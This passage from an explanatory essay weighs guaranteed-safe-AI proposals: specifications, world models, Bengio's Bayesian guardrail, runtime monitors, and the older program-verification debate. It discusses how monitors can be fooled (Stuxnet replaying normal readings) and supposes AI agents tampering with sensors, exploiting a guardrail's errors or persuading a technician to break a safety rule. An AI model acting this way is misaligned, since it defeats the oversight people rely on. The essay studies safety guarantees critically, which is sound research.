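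She then sketches a less restrictive system. Scientists would flag DNA fragments that might help something enter a cell, then look for an antibody that neutralises each one. Machines would refuse to make a fragment only if no antibody could be found for it. This would allow many useful drugs, but safety would also depend on detecting an outbreak and delivering the antibodies in time. Ammann says the plan is too hard for current technology.

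Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson have a strong case against proving DNA harmless, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't enforce an approved list. Even if a machine provably enforced the list, that wouldn't prove that it made only harmless DNA.

### States to avoid

Ammann's more general reply is that nobody needs to formalise human values. People can specify which states a particular system must avoid, and separately what they want it to achieve. Engineers call this a *reach-avoid problem*. For the water tank described earlier, the goal might be to reach 95 units within two hours, and the states to avoid would be all levels above 100. People can concentrate on getting the limit right, because a mistake there could cause a flood, whereas a mistake in the goal might waste some water.

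Specifying safety separately from performance works best when doing nothing is safe. The earlier lift rule, that the doors open only when the car is level with a floor, has the same weakness as the first sorting specification. A lift whose doors never open satisfies it but traps its passengers. For a hospital ventilator or a power grid, the safety specification has to require some performance, so the two can't be specified separately.

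People also have to think of the states they want to avoid, and the world model has to include them. If the model tracks only the water level, people cannot use it to write a rule against poisoning the water.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest that people can sometimes define harm for a particular context, and that using several specifications at once may be wise. A DNA synthesiser that enforced both the approved list and the cell-entry rule would let through less harm than one that enforced either rule alone, but it would also block every useful order that either rule blocks.

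Tegmark and Omohundro want to begin with properties that are easier to specify. They argue that provable safety can achieve "huge wins" even while nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans". In cybersecurity, for example, they consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

Another of their examples suggests that even requiring a password needs some care. They write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system could provably reject every other code and still let in anyone who tried eight zeros. The specification would need another rule about how people choose their codes, and stolen passwords would remain a problem. Both problems are still much easier to manage than defining harm, and software that provably cannot be entered without a password would be very valuable.

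### Finding the holes

Ammann would use narrow AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a draft specification. In the sorting example, a good search would quickly find the empty list. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* proposes a library of reusable specifications, which adversarial processes would keep challenging and refining. It also calls for research on how to become confident that a specification is complete.

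Such a search can reveal a mistake only if somebody recognises the result as unwanted, and it has the same limits as any other testing. With a proof, people would not have to rely on tests of the system, but they would still rely on something much like testing to judge the specification.

The specification may still be easier to examine than the AI, because people can publish it and keep improving it. Ammann argues that this lets many people scrutinise it and hold the people who write it to account. Tegmark and Omohundro also want humans to write the specification, with AI helping to make sure it covers every desirable property. Public scrutiny helps as long as reviewers can understand what they are reading. It would probably have caught the flaw in the first sorting specification, but a specification for a city's power grid could run to thousands of pages.

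### What the critics want to see

The commenter with a background in cryptography asked Omohundro why he was relatively optimistic, given that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler. The history of encryption shows why definitions take so long. An obvious definition of secure encryption, that an attacker who intercepts an encrypted message cannot recover the original, is too loose because the attacker might still recover half of it. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a much better definition, roughly that the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original except its length.

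Their definition did not cover an attacker who sends altered messages and watches how the recipient responds. By 1991, cryptographers had published definitions that did. But in 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could decrypt supposedly secure connections to some web servers by sending about a million altered messages and using the servers' error messages.

Cryptographers eventually arrived at good definitions, so trying to define harm may still be worthwhile. But their history gives reason to doubt that anyone will produce a reliable definition quickly, particularly since encryption involves only strings of symbols and should be easier to define than harm. Participants in a bet about a provably unpickable lock had similar trouble deciding what would count as picking it.

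The same commenter had asked whether Omohundro expected to formalise social systems and the properties people want them to have. Omohundro agreed that there were important philosophical questions but thought people should not try to answer them all now. He suggested formalising procedures for making collective choices, such as voting and prediction markets, so that people could trust whatever rules they chose later. However, a proof that officials counted the votes correctly would not show that the chosen rule was safe. The commenter thought the proposal was more feasible but much less ambitious, since it would do nothing about bioweapons designed by AI.

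Hatfield-Dodds's exercise is difficult for similar reasons. The task is to write a specification that keeps a biology laboratory safe without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt helped invent a method in which viruses that infect bacteria evolve continuously in the laboratory to produce useful proteins. A rule that the laboratory may contain only approved sequences would stop this work, because nobody knows in advance which sequences will evolve.

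Esvelt has also proposed *gene drives*, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, for instance to make mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria. A rule that no altered organism may survive outside the laboratory would prevent any use of gene drives. To allow some releases, the rule would have to state which changes to an ecosystem are acceptable.

An advocate could specify a narrower requirement, such as that an airlock's two doors are never open at the same time, or that a freezer of dangerous samples opens only for two authorised people. These are good specifications of states to avoid, and engineers could probably verify equipment that enforces them. They would prevent some accidents and thefts, but they would not make the research itself safe.

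### Principles in ordinary language

Developers who don't use formal methods also have to say what they want. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write principles in ordinary language, and an AI uses them to criticise and rate answers during training. These principles are also specifications, at grade 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Ammann acknowledges that most approaches to AI safety face a gap between intention and specification. She objects to Constitutional AI because it isn't entirely clear how the written principles affect the model's behaviour.

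Ordinary language has an advantage in unfamiliar cases. "Don't help anyone make a biological weapon" plausibly covers the new human virus and the wheat virus, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Someone who asks a language model in English to sort a list is unlikely to get an empty one back, because the model has learned what people usually expect. But the model may be wrong about what they expect, and a clever user may persuade it to ignore the principle. A formal rule is more likely to omit something everyone thought too obvious to mention, but the gatekeeper will enforce what the rule does cover every time, if the gatekeeper itself works.

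English can also be ambiguous about simple tasks. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical AI-written program produces the first list, and a user who wanted the second may not notice.

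### Turning intent into a specification

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses *intent formalization* to mean automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a few examples of correct results to complete specifications in a language designed for one type of task. He considers validation the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether the specifications are right.

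One method tests the specification before anyone has written the program. Testers collect inputs with their correct results, then alter the results to make them wrong. A good specification accepts the correct results and rejects the altered ones. (Lahiri calls these properties soundness and completeness respectively, while *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* uses the two words the other way round.)

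The score depends on which wrong results are chosen. Suppose the programmer tests her first sorting specification on 3, 1, 2 and uses the five incorrect orders of the three numbers as wrong results. The specification rejects all five, a perfect score. If she adds the empty list, the specification accepts it, and the score falls to five out of six. Lahiri therefore wants the wrong results to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

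This method found an error very similar to the one in the sorting example. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it didn't require the result to include every common element. An empty list would therefore always pass, yet expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". Across the full evaluation, the automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human reviewers had missed. Lahiri gives these as counts, so they don't show how often experts approve bad specifications, but they are a reason not to rely on public scrutiny alone.

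Specifications can be correct and still miss most errors. In a test on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, specifications written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. GPT-4 wrote much better ones than GPT-3.5, so newer models might well do better.

Asking the user the right questions helps too. TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user a possible output to accept or reject. For example, the user might see [2, 2] as the elements shared by the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, though the tasks were short benchmark problems.

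The most complete specifications Lahiri describes are for programs that read data in standard network formats. A system called 3DGen translated the formats' official documents from ordinary English into a specialised language, and another tool then produced programs that provably follow the resulting specifications. Together they have handled 20 formats, including those used to look up web addresses. The official documents, however, already described the formats in detail.

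Lahiri notes that it is unclear what such a specification would mean for a machine learning pipeline. TiCoder works because a developer can usually tell whether a list is the right one. But a biologist may be unable to tell which of two unfamiliar DNA sequences is dangerous, and in that case neither her answers nor a set of test cases can show whether the specification is right.

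## Does a guarantee about a model hold in the world?

Even if a specification captures exactly what people want, a verifier can prove only that a model of the world meets it. Dickson argues that, at least in the near term, no model of the physical world will be good enough for such a proof to count as a guarantee. His objection combines several problems, and advocates answer some better than others.

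### What a model can miss

Advocates accept Dickson's starting point, that a proof concerns symbols and cannot show whether the world matches them. He adds that nobody can predict precisely what a system will do without knowing its present state, or *initial conditions*. He notes that scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and it would still show only the brain's structure, not its activity.

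The science may also be incomplete. Hatfield-Dodds points to recently discovered RNA in the gut whose purpose nobody really knows, and a model cannot include effects that nobody has discovered. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics, though unfinished, appears to be completely accurate in some domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, seems to make no difference to today's AI systems. They suggest that the specification also require the system to stay where the theories are known to hold. Engineers can do this for a circuit by keeping it within a range of temperatures, but nobody can confine a human body to the biology that scientists understand.

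An adversary will look for whatever the model leaves out. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could alter memory it had no permission to change by reading neighbouring cells more than a hundred thousand times in quick succession. A proof that the program never writes to that memory would still be valid. Ordinary programs rarely read memory this way, so the usual model of memory had been accurate enough until people tried to break it. Engineers can include the effect in their models now that it has been discovered.

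Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to harm people only if it could predict the results of its actions. If so, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network, in a form that is no use to people who need a model they can audit.

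### A lander and a car

Dickson's account of the Perseverance rover needs some correction. He writes that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proved that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. His source, Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, describes checks on the design of the navigation system, which compared photographs taken during the descent with a map. Some of these checks cover signals passing between parts of a chip that run on different clocks, which suggests that the engineers verified a digital circuit, not a program.

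The article's title implies a much broader guarantee than its text, which claims only that the method made the design "bug-free in all legal input scenarios". Legal inputs are those the engineers assumed could occur, so the proof did not cover a faulty camera that sent something else.

Dickson's failure rate of 50% is about right for landings. Smithsonian Magazine reported when Perseverance arrived that about half of all attempted Mars landings had failed. But that figure covers several decades and several countries' missions, so it probably overstates the risk to Perseverance. It was the fifth rover NASA had landed on Mars, and none of the earlier four were lost on landing. If the engineers verified a circuit rather than software, Dickson's estimate that software accounts for a fifth of the risk would also not measure the value of their proof.

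His main point still holds after these corrections. Engineers had to test the vision system to find out whether it would recognise real terrain, and JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) mentions rigorous testing on Earth. Engineers did use formal methods on software for the earlier Curiosity rover, but those checks were also about the program rather than Mars. *Communications of the ACM* reports that they checked for deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and for errors that depend on which part acts first.

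His other case is the autonomous car. Its sensors are noisy and cannot detect everything, and neural networks turn their readings into estimates of where things are. A verifier could prove that the car's planner keeps 2 metres away from every pedestrian in its model, but that proof doesn't cover a pedestrian the camera misses, because she isn't in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one of their examples. They would write the specification for the whole car, because nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The full specification would apply only in listed scenarios. Outside them, a backup system would have to meet a smaller set of requirements, under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The design is sensible, but it falls well short of proving that the car will never hit anyone.

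### Allowing for more than can happen

The main reply to Dickson is that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If an overflow can't happen in such a model, it can't happen in reality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The model can be correct without specifying whether the temperature will be 20 or 45.

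To show that a model is sound in this sense, engineers have to establish that it describes the starting state correctly, and that whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model allows a matching move. If both conditions hold, everything the system does, over any number of steps, has a counterpart in the model.

This largely answers the objection about initial conditions. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 90 but may be off by up to 1 unit. The AI plans to pump in 3 units an hour for two hours, and rain may add up to 1 unit an hour. The highest possible level is 99, so the verifier can approve the plan without knowing exactly how full the tank is. If the gauge might be off by 3 units, the highest possible level would be 101 and the verifier would reject the plan.

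The answer fails for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. An error of 1 millimetre that doubles every day grows to more than a kilometre after 20 days.

Allowing for more also has a cost in simple systems. If the tank starts at exactly 90, the highest level after two hours is 90 + 2(*q* + *r*), where *q* is the pumping rate and *r* is the most rain the model allows per hour. To keep the level at or below 100, *q* + *r* must be no more than 5. The more rain the model allows, the less the AI may pump, and the lower the level it can promise to reach if no rain falls:

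| Most rain allowed per hour | Fastest safe pumping per hour | Level reached if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 3 | 2 | 94 |
| 5 | 0 | 90 |
| 6 | No safe plan | – |

If the goal is to reach 95, as in the earlier example, the model can allow at most 2.5 units of rain an hour. If it allows 6, two hours of rain may bring the level to 102 even with the pump off, so the verifier cannot certify any plan, including doing nothing. A model that allowed unlimited rain would certainly cover the real weather, but it would be useless because the verifier could not certify any plan then either.

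In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. This dismissal is too sweeping for the tank, where better engineering can improve the trade-off. Suppose the pump runs at 2.5 units an hour but stops when the level reaches 95. The AI can now guarantee both the goal and the limit with up to 4 units of rain an hour. In the worst case, the level reaches 95 after 46 minutes, and rain alone then raises it to 99.9. A drain that removed 2 units an hour would allow for 6 units of rain, since the level would reach only 98 with the pump off. Omohundro makes a similar point about bridges, whose engineers follow rules that have worked before and know the conditions under which their equations hold.

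Designers cannot control how pedestrians behave, though. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from a car's path, and the model allows her to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. She could reach the car's path in one second. If the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it can stop in time only if it was travelling at 13 km/h or less. Drivers go faster because they assume that people on the pavement will stay there. A model built on this assumption is not a sound over-approximation, because the assumption is usually but not always true.

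Engineers also have to justify the limits in the model. Some follow from the equipment, such as the most water a pipe can carry, but others have to come from records. If engineers set the tank's limit at the heaviest rain in 50 years, next year still has about a one in 51 chance of breaking the record, even in a stable climate. They can add a safety margin, but this reduces what they can prove.

Ammann's example of a model that was good enough in practice is the simulation Google DeepMind used to train a table-tennis robot. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, and Ammann says the robot played well enough to beat most people. But she acknowledges that the approximation had no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that simple models can support good performance, but not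 that people can prove how wrong those models might be. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI requires over-approximation only "if feasible".

### Three ways to represent uncertainty

With a fixed limit, heavy rain is either possible or impossible in the model. Modellers can instead give heavy rain a probability, such as the 1% chance in the earlier version of the tank.

If the records are too short to support an exact figure, the modellers can use a set of probability distributions in which the chance of heavy rain ranges from 0.5% to 4%. The verifier has to use the worst distribution in the set, so it can guarantee only that the risk is at most 4%. This guarantee is weaker, but the modellers don't have to claim to know the exact chance.

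They can also allow heavy rain without assigning it a probability, as though an adversary could choose the weather. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*. The verifier then rejects the plan, because nothing in the model makes heavy rain unlikely. Nondeterminism suits real adversaries, since someone who wants the tank to overflow will choose the timing deliberately.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in general nondeterministically, because they doubt anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable. The verifier would then have to check the specification against everything the model allows a person to do. A model can combine nondeterminism with probabilities, for example by assigning probabilities to rain while allowing a neighbour either to open a valve or to leave it closed.

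Building tools that handle all of this at scale is still a research goal. ARIA says in its May 2026 programme thesis that it wants a common mathematical framework for uncertainty with and without known probabilities. It suggests that researchers may have to verify the consistency of scientific models, such as those of the climate, epidemics and the economy, instead of their correctness, but a consistent model could still be wrong about the world.

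### Keeping several theories in play

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI consider many theories of the world at once, instead of relying on people to write one model that covers everything. The AI assigns each theory a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. When an agent proposes an action, a guardrail calculates the risk of harm under every theory that is still plausible and uses the highest figure.

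Suppose another tank has an outlet pipe that is, at first, equally likely to be clear or partly blocked. A plan to fill the tank has a 0.1% chance of causing an overflow if the pipe is clear and a 40% chance if it is partly blocked. The level falls every night if the pipe is clear, and on a random half of nights if it is partly blocked.

After the level has fallen on seven nights in a row, the odds are 128 to 1 that the pipe is clear. Averaging over the two theories gives a risk of about 0.4%, so an operator who accepts risks of up to 1% would go ahead. But if the pipe is partly blocked, the risk is 40%. The guardrail would reject the plan as long as a blockage remained plausible.

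To decide which theories are still plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. They prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guardrail never drops the true theory. Whenever the true theory is kept, the highest risk under any kept theory is at least as high as the true risk.

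For the pipe, the operator might choose a *δ* of 1%. Both theories started at 50%, so whichever is true, *α* must be below 0.5%, say 0.45%. After seven nights, the probability of a blockage is 1 in 129, or about 0.8%, and the guardrail keeps the blockage theory. If the level falls again on the eighth night, the probability drops to 1 in 257, or about 0.4%. The guardrail then drops the theory and lowers its estimate of the risk from 40% to 0.1%. If the pipe is blocked, the guardrail would wrongly drop the theory only if the level happened to fall on all eight nights. The chance of that is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, which is within the permitted 1%.

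This result holds even if the observations depend on each other, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove that a simpler rule eventually works if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the risk of harm it predicts, then uses the risk from the theory with the highest product. But the theorem does not include the number of observations needed, so an operator could not use it to tell whether the rule was reliable yet.

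Both results assume that the true theory is on the list. If someone upstream is about to open a valve, and neither theory about the pipe allows for that possibility, the bound offers no protection. The chance that every theory is wrong is therefore part of *d*, the doubt about the model in the earlier bound *e* + *d*. A longer list reduces that chance but makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally likely theories and a *δ* of 1%, *α* would have to be below one in 100 million, so the guardrail would keep even some very improbable theories.

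Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. With a small *α*, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With *α* close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The experiment shows that *α* trades safety against usefulness, but it doesn't show that the cautious method balances them better than averaging does.

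Their theory covers one kind of interference with the evidence, which is tampering with sensors. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record it. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two, so with a small enough *α* the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering with the sensors is a harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the initial attempt.

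Bengio has since proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and could act as a guardrail for other AIs. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop it. A realistic version could not calculate all theories' probabilities exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them. The proofs do not cover that network's errors, and the 2024 paper lists stopping the agent from learning to exploit them as an open problem.

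### What a monitor can catch

Runtime monitors can be useful when a guarantee depends on a model, because the model's assumptions may be false. Hatfield-Dodds's remark that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real therefore does not apply to this kind of guarantee. But monitoring helps only if someone can detect a false assumption and respond before the harm occurs.

In the earlier example, the tank's operator could notice heavy rain on the gauge in time to stop the pump. But if a burst main adds 60 units an hour, the tank overflows in less than ten minutes, perhaps before she looks at the gauge. Checking it more often would not help much, because stopping the pump does not stop the water from the burst main.

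The backup plan therefore has to work in the conditions that made the original model fail, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues give their car's backup system weaker assumptions. ARIA hopes to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as a single system. The proof would still depend on a model, but it could allow for some failures of the main controller's assumptions.

An adversary may also deceive the monitor. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, recorded normal readings and replayed them while it changed the machines' speed. A monitor that compared those readings with a model would have found nothing wrong.

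Advocates have a strong case for power grids and water systems when trouble builds up visibly and operators have time to act. When harm is immediate and irreversible, a monitor that detects only the harm gives almost no protection, and safety depends on the original model. A monitor can sometimes detect danger earlier. The car Dalrymple and colleagues describe would check whether it was still in the conditions it was designed for, so it could slow down as fog gathered, before its camera missed anyone. Warning signs are much harder to identify for an AI that is about to persuade a laboratory technician to break a safety rule.

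## The program verification dispute of the 1970s to 1990s

Decades ago, computer scientists argued over many of these points in relation to payroll systems, compilers and missile warnings. By 1969, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare had published a general method for proving that a program does what it should. The programmer writes down what must be true before the program runs and what should be true when it finishes, then proves that the instructions guarantee the second given the first. Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) quotes Hoare's view that people can in principle work out everything a program will do from its text, "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

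Two attacks on this idea became famous. In the first, computer scientists argued that nobody would read the proofs. In the second, a philosopher argued that no proof could guarantee what a physical machine would do.

### Who would read the proof?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians trust theorems because of a social process, and that a proof alone settles little. A mathematician first shows a proof to colleagues. If they find it convincing, she writes it up, referees examine it, and other people restate the theorem, generalise it and use it. A published proof can still be wrong. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before another mathematician found the flaw.

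De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would take this trouble over a proof about a program. The proof for even a tiny program might fill dozens of pages and contain no ideas worth borrowing. People would have to accept such a proof on faith or reject it.

De Millo and colleagues also doubted that real programs had specifications worth proving them against. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of an operating system filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete. They pointed out that no proof can close the specification gap between what people want a program to do and what its formal specification says. Real programs change constantly, and they saw no reason why a proof of one version should help with the next, even if only one line had changed.

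De Millo and colleagues also worried that proof could make failures worse, because designers who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards against failure. They called this the Titanic effect. They pointed to Euclid, a programming language whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program written in it.

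The journal printed eleven letters about the paper under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), and nine were broadly supportive. One manager was grateful to learn why he didn't need to wait for formal proofs. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. In his experience, the expensive mistakes were in specifications. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which maintenance and enhancement took 48% of staff time. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of that, or about 8% of all staff time.

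### Letting a machine read it

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, had already attacked the version of the paper that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis presented at a conference in 1977. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he accused them of making verification look hopeless by assuming clumsy proofs that took 66 lines for every line of program. He said that researchers did exchange and judge each other's proofs, and that a good mathematician arranges an argument to avoid needless formal detail. He also thought they had confused a love of perfection with a claim to have achieved it.

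In the 1979 letters, W.D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, gave the example of a colleague who could not explain why a certain sorting program always stopped. The program compares two neighbouring numbers in a list. If they are in order, it moves one place right. If they aren't, it swaps them and moves one place left, or right if it is already at the start. Because its position goes up and down, it is not obvious that the program must stop.

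Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw the answer, and he drove back to explain it. Let *U* be the number of pairs in the list, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order, let *I* be the program's position, and let *n* be the length of the list. The quantity 2*U* − *I* + (*n* − 1) falls at every step. A move to the right lowers it by at least 1. A swap followed by a move to the left lowers 2*U* by 2 and raises −*I* by 1, so the total falls by 1. For the list 3, 1, 2, the values are 5, 2, 1 and 0. Since the quantity is a whole number and can't be negative while the program runs, the program must stop.

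De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had proved their point. He had thought about the program on his way home, they said, because it was eleven lines long and interesting. They doubted that he would do the same for a report-writing routine in an accounting package.

Maurer's better answer was that nobody has to read a formal proof. People don't read the machine code that a compiler produces either, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He estimated that a computer could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, an early attempt to derive mathematics from formal logic, in less than two hours. John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, wrote that verification researchers had always expected correctness proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand. In his draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), he described the goal as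 having programmers debug a proof that a computer can check, instead of testing the program on cases.

Another of the letters raised the question of who would verify the verifier. McCarthy answered that a widely used verifier is a single program, so people can justify spending a lot of effort on it. This brings back the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought was missing, because a community that would never read a million dull proofs can still examine the one program that checks them.

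De Millo and colleagues had predicted that an automatic verifier would always reject a large real program, because any human creation of that size contains mistakes. Maurer agreed that full automation was infeasible for all but the simplest programs, but thought a verifier would be useful even if people had to guide it. De Millo and colleagues replied that if a proof no longer guaranteed perfection, somebody should show that verification found errors at least as well as ordinary testing did. That was a fair request, and in 1979 nobody could meet it. Maurer was offering to verify a two-page cheque-printing program for about $10,000, and admitted that this wasn't worth the money.

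Leslie Lamport, another of the letter writers, compared testing a program to checking a theorem in geometry by drawing a few diagrams. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but had presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and the wild hopes of verification's most naive supporters. He added that there had been quite a few of them.

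### A program and the machine that runs it

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, made an objection that would apply even if people loved reading proofs. James Fetzer was a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, and his argument went roughly like this:

1. A proof can give certainty only about abstract things, such as numbers and algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.
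3. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a computer runs a program.

He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In the earlier example of removing a minus sign, a verifier can allow for 32-bit arithmetic, but it can't rule out a stray particle flipping one of the bits.

Ten researchers responded with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and attacked the editors for publishing it. They said that nobody in the field claimed absolute certainty about physical computers. One of the ten was Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose book Hatfield-Dodds now recommends to advocates of guaranteed safe AI. The journal's editor replied that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer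 had revised it four times, while Fetzer compared the ten to religious zealots.

The question of whether anyone held the view Fetzer attacked is harder to settle than either side suggested. In another passage that Rapaport quotes, Hoare promised a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", so he had made an exception for hardware faults. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, later pointed out that people were also quoting Hoare selectively. They left the words "in any given environment" out of one famous sentence. After another bold passage, Hoare had immediately conceded that "all the actual evidence" was against him.

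Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing completely unnecessary. McCarthy came close to that view when he described the goal as eliminating tests on cases, although he also listed ways a verified program could fail, including a faulty machine and a wrong manual. Some of the enthusiasm Fetzer attacked was real. In a later online post, Fetzer said he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is roughly how his critics saw it.

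### Barwise's two questions

The logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the dispute by distinguishing a mathematical model from the thing it describes. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he called confusing the two the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about a program applies to a real computer only if the model fits that computer. Engineers' calculations of the load on a beam depend on a model in the same way, and engineers still find them useful.

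Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most models, because people designed computers and understand them quite well. Three other critics of Fetzer had also argued that physical circuits behave very nearly like their logical counterparts. Barwise therefore sided with the verifiers on whether a computer will carry out an algorithm correctly.

He was much less confident that the whole system would do its job. That depends on the system's surroundings and its users, including what they believe about the program and want from it. Compared with modelling all that, he wrote, modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake". He expected the dangerous failures to come from situations the modellers had not anticipated.

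McCarthy made a similar distinction using a program that helps control airport landings. One specification might require that the program never clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. People can check that from the program's text. Another might require that the aircraft land safely. To prove that, they would need a theory covering the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and any aircraft not using the system. McCarthy thought that discussions that ignored this difference were "doomed to confusion".

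Brian Cantwell Smith had made the point a few years earlier in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), using a false alarm from 1960. An American missile-warning system had mistaken the rising moon for a massive attack (Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). Smith asked what it would have meant if someone had proved that system correct. The program could have followed its specification exactly and still reported an attack if the people who wrote the specification had not thought about the moon.

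### What had anyone proved about VIPER?

In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses where a mistake could kill people. Its promoters advertised it as the first commercial microprocessor whose design had been proved correct. The researchers described the chip at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates, and the proof was supposed to show that each level matched the one above.

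Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, did much of this work with a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks every step. She completed the proof for the first step down and part of the second. The designers relied mainly on simulation and other checks for the gates.

Cohn then published a paper about what such work could show. She argued that a proof relates one description of a chip to another and doesn't cover the physical chip or the designers' intentions. Her colleague Paulson notes that verifiers also assume some less critical functions are correct, because checking everything costs too much. Both sides of the quarrel over Fetzer cited Cohn with approval. The ten angry researchers listed one of her reports as recommended reading, and Fetzer praised her paper on proof, although she had signed a different letter rejecting his argument.

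Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER products, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging that the Ministry had misrepresented the proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who later wrote *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computer proof, had predicted with two colleagues in 1987 that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a proof. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court ruled on the question. The dispute was about what buyers had been entitled to understand by "proved", and a sentence listing the levels the proof covered would have prevented most of it.

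### How the old arguments fared

In a 1996 talk, Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof. He answered that programmers, like other engineers, had reviewed designs, tested heavily, fixed errors in products already in wide use, and built in extra protection. He thought formal methods had played only a small direct part, though they had given programmers useful ways of thinking. His account was close to what De Millo and colleagues had recommended in 1979, when Hoare was one of the people they were arguing against.

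MacKenzie's figures on accidents support Barwise's concern about users. He counted about 1,100 deaths in computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992, with a wide margin of error. He attributed only about 3% of them to software errors, so a perfect proof of every program would have prevented few of the deaths. More than 90% involved problems in how people and computers interacted.

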